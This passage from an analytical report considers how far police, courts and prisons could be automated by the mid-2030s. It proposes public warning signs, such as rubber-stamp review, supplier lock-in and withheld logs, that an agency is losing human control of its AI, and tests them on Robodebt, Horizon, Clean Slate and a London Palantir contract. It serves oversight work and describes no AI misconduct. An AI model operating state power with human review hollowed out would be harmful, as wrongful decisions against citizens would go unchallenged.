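His hope that people will respond in time is harder to accept in the case of courts and police. The public knew about the faults in Horizon years before the prosecutions ended. In Velland, a government that changed its mind in 2050 would have 60 judges left to train new ones. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions meant to correct one another can fail together. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

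Leaders can also keep an office after losing its power. British courts still act in the king's name, though he has no say in their rulings. But kings fought wars to keep their power, so today's presidents would very likely notice if they were losing theirs.

### Which functions could become automatic?

The judgements below are for the mid-2030s. They rest on the obstacles described so far and assume steady progress in AI and robotics.

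| Function | Small, centralised state | Large federal state | Main obstacle to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Full automation plausible | Plausible in some cities or states | Human appeals |
| Small claims | Level four likely | Level four in a few places, with consent | Disputed facts, human appeals |
| Bail | Level two, with automatic release for minor charges | Level one or two | Reluctance to let a machine detain people |
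| Criminal trials | Level two, or four for minor offences that people admit | Level one or two | Fact-finding, juries |
| Surveillance | Level three or four | Level three or four in big cities | None for detecting; it can't act alone |
| Arrest | People, with remote-controlled robots | People | Robots that can hold someone safely |
| Prison custody | Level three in quiet wings | Small trials | Emergencies in cells |

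Fines are closest to full automation because the offence is simple and a bank can collect the money. Small claims are harder because somebody has to decide who is telling the truth, for example about what was said in a phone call. Two people disputing a deposit might agree to accept a machine's guess, but a tenant facing eviction probably wouldn't.

A government could automate bail in one direction only, by automatically releasing people whom a judge would almost certainly release anyway and sending everyone else to a hearing. That would spare many people a night in a cell. But a machine would then decide who gets a hearing, and a later government could tighten the rule without defendants noticing.

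Paar (2026) argues that AI can't do a judge's job because it lacks the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a decision, and that these limits are structural. The Chicago experiments cast doubt on the claim about legal skills, and judges themselves don't always justify their decisions honestly. The claim about establishing facts is the strongest, because nobody has yet published a fair test in which models and judges question the same witnesses. Unlike guilty pleas, contested criminal trials therefore look safe from full automation into the 2030s.

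Prisons could probably run quiet wings with very few officers by then, but if a government dismissed its last officers, prisoners would soon die in their cells and the government couldn't explain those deaths away.

A small centralised country can automate sooner because one ministry controls the records, the budget and often the law. A federation moves unevenly. Suppose each of 50 states independently has a 5% chance of letting machines decide small claims by 2035. There is a 92% chance that at least one does and practically no chance that all do. A federation may therefore be among the first places to try automatic justice but among the last to have it everywhere. The states wouldn't decide fully independently, since they copy each other and buy from the same companies, so a success in one could spread quickly.

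### What forecasters have said

The closest forecasts we found cover narrower questions, and few people contributed to them. In October 2025, 18 traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 49% chance of a yes to *Will the Brazilian judiciary introduce some kind of AI jurisdiction before 2030?* An optional system could count as a yes, but AI decisions that the courts presented as a human judge's would not. Brazil is a large federation, so a yes would mean that level four, or something close to it, had reached the kind of country where we expect it only in places (see the table above).

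Another question, Manifold's *Will a LLM-based AI be used for a law enforcement decision* before 2025, covered decisions in any country, such as whether to investigate or arrest someone. It resolved as no, which shows how recent these uses are but not how fast they will spread.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Terence Mauri probably not a superforecaster* (2021), asked what percentage of one commentator's predictions about "robotic judges" in 2070 would come true. The median answer from 22 forecasters was 7.7%. This measures how accurate they expected him to be, not how likely robot judges are. In August 2025 the site also showed 60% for "Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?" "Administrative disempowerment" could cover anything from one agency that can't work without its software to a state that people no longer control.

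None of these forecasts gives a probability that any country will fully automate its police, courts or prisons, and the evidence is too limited to support a precise one.

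## What warning signs would appear first?

Even without a reliable forecast, outsiders can watch for the steps that lead to full automation, because most of them leave a public record, such as a statute, a budget or a contract. A journalist or a legislator's assistant could check the twelve signs below without seeing any software. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, which will often be correct.

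Three sources add evidence that the earlier sections have not covered. Jukes's public letter *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (2026) defends a plan by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) to buy analysis software. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the safeguards that American federal agencies report for their AI systems. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026) records how that force describes its use of AI.

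| Group | Sign | What it shows | Where to look | Reading in 2026 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A law stops requiring a person to decide | A formal check has gone | Statutes, regulations | Britain: gone for most decisions, kept for most that use sensitive data | The rule also held up harmless decisions |
| Law | Silence counts as approval | People get a human only if they ask | Statutes, official letters | Netherlands: an unpaid traffic fine rises by half, then doubles | Most people who stay silent have no objection |
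| Staffing | Headcount falls while caseload holds | Software is doing the work, or nobody is | Budgets, workforce statistics | Britain: the Met must lose 1,150 posts after losing 3,300 (Jukes) | A budget gap that would exist anyway |
| Staffing | Posts stay empty and fewer recruits train | Soon nobody could take the work back | Vacancy figures, academy intakes | India: nearly one in five lower-court judges' posts empty in December 2025 | Slow appointments |
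| Review | Reviewers almost never change a result | Review may be a formality | Agency statistics, audits | Spain: police accept about 95% of VioGén's scores, on an old figure | The system is usually right |
| Review | Time per case falls | Reviewers can't find reasons to disagree | Staff hours divided by cases | Britain: the Met hoped to cut one kind of search from 80 staff hours to one (Jukes) | The software removes drudgery |
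| Review | Each operator watches more machines | Supervision shrinks to an occasional glance | Police plans, job adverts | Singapore: one operator can watch several, with no published limit | Mature machines rarely need help |
| Procurement | One supplier, with no exit clause or data export | The agency can't leave later | Tenders, contracts | Germany: Baden-Württemberg's police hold their own data but need Palantir's help to run its software | A specialised product in a young market |
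| Force | Machines may use force without a person's command | A refusal no longer stops an order | Weapons laws, rules of engagement | Singapore: no; an officer triggers the prison robot's spray | A fast response can protect a victim |
| Force | Fewer people can command the machines | A ruler needs fewer loyal people | Chains of command, training records | Singapore: unknown, because the prison service doesn't publish its rules of engagement | A small team is easier to train well |
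| Openness | People don't learn that a machine decided, or how to appeal | Wrong decisions go unchallenged | Official letters, registers | United States: 16 of 445 high-impact federal systems list a working appeal process (AI Analytics) | Agencies left most entries blank, and a blank is not a "no" |
| Openness | Agencies withhold logs and lists of uses | Outsiders can't check the other signs | Registers, freedom-of-information replies | Australia: the federal police withhold detailed uses (APS AI Tracker) | Criminals could exploit the details |

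### Early signs and late ones

The first warning signs would appear in contracts and training figures. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract for Palantir's software in March 2025, and technicians were still connecting it sixteen months later. Training a German police officer takes about three years, so a small intake this year means a shortage of officers at the end of the decade.

London has a useful baseline for police skill at recognising suspects. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures that Mike Neville, a former detective, saw as a result of a freedom-of-information request. In the year to March 2025 the Met identified 10,431 suspects from images. Facial recognition software identified only 2,126 of them, and people recognised the other 80%. Neville founded the Met's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, so he has a stake in the argument. But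 repeating the request every year would show whether the skill was disappearing while some officers could still teach it.

The time spent on each case also falls early, at least where a backlog leads to gradual automation. In the invented country of Velland, judges were spending a third less time on each case by 2030. The number of judges had started to fall by 2034, but the law did not change until 2040, so a campaigner who waited for that would have been ten years late. If a leader sets a deadline for automation, the order could reverse, because the ministry may change the law first and cut staff afterwards.

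The two force signs appear too late to be very useful as warnings. By the time a machine is allowed to use force without a command, and only a few people can direct it, most of the officers who might have refused an order are gone. Secrecy can also appear too late, because once an agency stops releasing its logs, outsiders can no longer see the review signs either.

In an emergency, a government can suspend appeals overnight, so there may be no warning signs. The best preparation is to ask what each AI system already in use could do to people if nobody heard their appeals.

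### Why one sign is weak evidence

Three of the signs appeared in a June 2026 letter from Matt Jukes, the Met's deputy commissioner. He wrote that the force had to cut 1,150 posts to start the next financial year at a size it could afford. He wanted to pay Palantir about £25 million a year for two years for software to search and analyse the Met's records. Searching for about 50 people across 50 intelligence reports can take ten staff about eight hours. With software that ranked the results by risk, one person would need an hour, cutting staff time per name from 96 minutes to just over one. The Met had reviewed the suppliers on a government purchasing list and found only one that could do the job.

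Jukes had a reasonable answer to each point. The budget gap was forcing cuts with or without the software. People in intelligence work spend much of their time copying and pasting between Word and Excel files. The contract would have run for one year, with an option on a second, so that the Met could test the market again. After the mayor's office blocked the deal, the Met began looking for about 500 posts to cut from the front line instead of the back office.

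The staff cuts and the faster searches are even more worrying together. A force that keeps its ten searchers can use the 79 hours it saves to check the names that the software ranked as low risk, but if it has already cut those posts, nobody is left to do this and a mistake in the ranking will probably stay hidden.

Each additional sign makes it more likely that an agency is losing control of its AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies that use AI, 10 are losing control of it. Any given sign appears at 80% of those 10 agencies and at 30% of the other 90. An agency that shows one particular sign then has a 23% chance of being among the 10. With two signs the chance is 44%, and with three it is 68%.

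This assumes that the signs occur independently, and often they don't. A budget cut can reduce staff, shorten reviews and shrink the recruit intake at once, so that three signs are little more evidence than one. The strongest evidence comes from signs that have no innocent cause in common. For example, a need to save money could explain shorter reviews, but not why the same agency had stopped telling people that it used software.

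### Two old failures and a false alarm

Robodebt and Horizon are a generous test of this list, because the signs were chosen partly in hindsight. The third column shows Pennsylvania's Clean Slate system, which has worked well. People with an old, minor conviction once had to petition a judge to hide it from employers. Under a state law passed in 2018, the courts' computers now list the eligible cases every month. The state police have 30 days to object, and a court then signs one order for the whole list.

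| Sign | Robodebt, Australia | Horizon, Britain | Clean Slate, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law drops a check | No | Yes, in 2000 | Yes, in 2018 |
| Silence counts as approval | Yes, from 2016 | No | Yes, from 2019 |
| Time per case collapses | Yes, from 2016 | No | Yes, from 2019 |
| One supplier, hard to leave | No | Yes, from 1999 | No |
| People don't learn what the machine did | Yes, from 2016 | Yes | Yes, from 2019 |
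| Agency withholds records | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone who received a Robodebt letter could have spotted two of the signs. People who didn't reply got a debt based on their averaged income, and the letters did not properly explain the averaging. The press was also reporting the jump in letters by early 2017, almost three years before the government conceded that such debts were invalid. Ministers and senior officials continued the scheme anyway. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated in 2017 and criticised the letters but did not settle whether the averaging was lawful.

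Watching parliament for changes to the law would not have revealed Robodebt in advance, because the government ignored its lawyers' advice and went ahead with the scheme without changing the law.

In the Horizon case, the legal warning sign appeared early but didn't help. English prosecutors who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice. The change took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon and about fifteen years before the prosecutions ended. But the repeal applied to computer evidence in all criminal cases, so it didn't point to any particular system.

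Signs based on how officials review a machine's recommendations showed nothing for Horizon, because no official was doing such a review. Investigators and prosecutors treated the software's figures as fact. The signs that did point to trouble were about secrecy. The Post Office told postmasters that nobody else was having problems, and it kept Fujitsu's list of known errors to itself. People could learn that the problems were shared only by comparing postmasters' stories, as journalists did in 2009. The Post Office, its lawyers and most courts dismissed the complaints.

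Clean Slate shows four warning signs, as many as each of the failures, so by a simple count it would have looked as dangerous as Robodebt. It has sealed records for more than a million people, and an early complaint was that it left out people who still owed court fees.

The difference is that Clean Slate lifts a burden from people, as Abu Dhabi's software does when it cancels a travel ban after someone pays. Restricting the list to systems that take something away, such as money, liberty or a licence, would remove both. It would keep the Dutch speeding fine, which hasn't caused harm on Robodebt's scale, but that seems about right because faulty home-zone fines reached thousands of Dutch drivers before anyone caught the mistake. One false alarm isn't enough to estimate how often false alarms occur, so an auditor would have to score every system an agency runs, including the dull ones.

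### Who could keep watch

In London, the mayor's policing office had the most power to scrutinise the Met because it has to approve the force's largest contracts. In May 2026 it refused the Palantir deal because the Met had seriously considered only one supplier. Police Professional's *London mayor blocks proposed MPS contract with Palantir* (2026) adds that the office reportedly feared depending too much on one company's platform. The London Assembly, an elected body that scrutinises the mayor, called in the deputy mayor to answer questions, according to its *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026). Reporters also examined the data protection assessment for an earlier Palantir trial at the Met, and Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) describes gaps in transparency and in how the force consulted its staff. Ordinary rules on spending and data were enough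 for this scrutiny, without a law about AI.

The case also shows how an oversight body can weaken its own position. The mayor's spokesperson had raised concerns about firms that act "contrary to London's values", and Palantir sued, calling the decision politicised. Prinsley (2026) reports in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir's 'values'* that the two sides settled in October, costing taxpayers up to £3.3 million. The policing office said that values had played no part and that Palantir was free to bid again.

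Jukes describes the earlier trial, which looks for misconduct among the Met's own staff, as a three-month pilot that the Met extended by another three months. Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) reports that in June the mayor's office allowed twelve more months while the Met holds an open competition. A trial that lasts six times as long as planned is an early sign of lock-in, although Jukes credits it with exposing serious corruption, which is a good reason to keep it running.

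Auditors can see more than reporters can. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has audited facial recognition at five police forces and found mixed results, with "significant improvements" still to make, according to its *Facial recognition in policing*. It audited forces by consent, so one with something to hide might not have agreed. In the United States, Forethought would like the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to have more capacity to check AI in national security work, and would like protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress. Whistleblowers can report signs that no document records, but there will be fewer whistleblowers as software replaces staff.

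### What the public registers leave out

The American register is the most detailed. Federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, and 41 agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025. The list leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The list also covers only federal agencies, so it misses most American police forces. Totals can also rise because reporting changes. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because the agency began to report research projects.

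Agencies must give more detail about "high-impact" uses, such as how they tested the system and how people can appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment when the Department of Justice published its list of AI uses, according to Hansen's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

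The definition of "high-impact" is the register's biggest weakness. A use counts only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can exclude a system by concluding that the officer who looks at the score made the decision. If officers accept nearly every score, the register will miss the systems that matter most. Agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they weren't. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses since the previous year, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. Some of those decisions may be correct, but downgrades are easy to spot and worth questioning. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

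Britain's algorithmic transparency records are tidier but cover less. Central government departments have had to publish them since 2025, and there were 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The duty does not cover local police forces. A separate police register should list what each tool does, its risks and how the force reduces them. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that disclosure will probably follow the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, and that ministers "expect" chief constables to take part. In *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, the National Police Chiefs' Council promised a first version for the autumn.

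Academics currently have a better list of AI uses in criminal justice than the state does. Statewatch's *England and Wales* describes a university project that found 70 uses of AI in policing, prosecution, prisons and probation, at least 27 of them active. William Webster, the government's biometrics and surveillance watchdog, has said his office found "no evidence" of police forces following the national model for deciding what technology to buy.

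The EU's database will be the hardest for outsiders to read. Public authorities will have to register their high-risk systems, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that the public can't see, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that police can also leave out some of the details that other users must give. Even after the delayed high-risk duties start, they will cover a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), though public authorities' systems must still meet their 2030 deadline. This year's changes did keep a useful rule that companies must register their system even if they decide it isn't high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so regulators can at least see who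 claims the exemption.

Smaller registers vary in quality. New York City's latest yearly list of algorithmic tools includes a record number of agencies and tools, according to NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Australian agencies have had to publish AI statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or contain little information. The APS AI Tracker saves each version of these statements. It shows that the federal police currently require a person to review what the AI produces, and readers could find the date if that commitment ever disappeared.

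All these registers list tools, but the earliest signs are rates of use and review. British police run more than 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on recorded images, according to the New Statesman, and a register could show them all as one entry. Neither the American form nor the planned British police register covers how long a reviewer spends on each case or how often reviewers disagree with the machine. Agencies could easily add both figures, because the software already records when someone opens a file and what they change.

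Some of this evidence exists, but outsiders can't see it. When an officer edits a police report drafted by a program, the changes show how closely the officer checked it. Police1's *AI in Policing* says most of these tools don't let defence lawyers compare the two versions. It is a press release and so a weak source, though whoever issued it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. A court could order police to keep the first draft.

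The signs are hardest to read in countries where a ruler faces few other checks. The United Arab Emirates plans to log everything its government's AI agents do, but the log belongs to the government. Outsiders rely mostly on official announcements, which can overstate progress, and the country has no equivalent of the London watchers with the power to block a contract.
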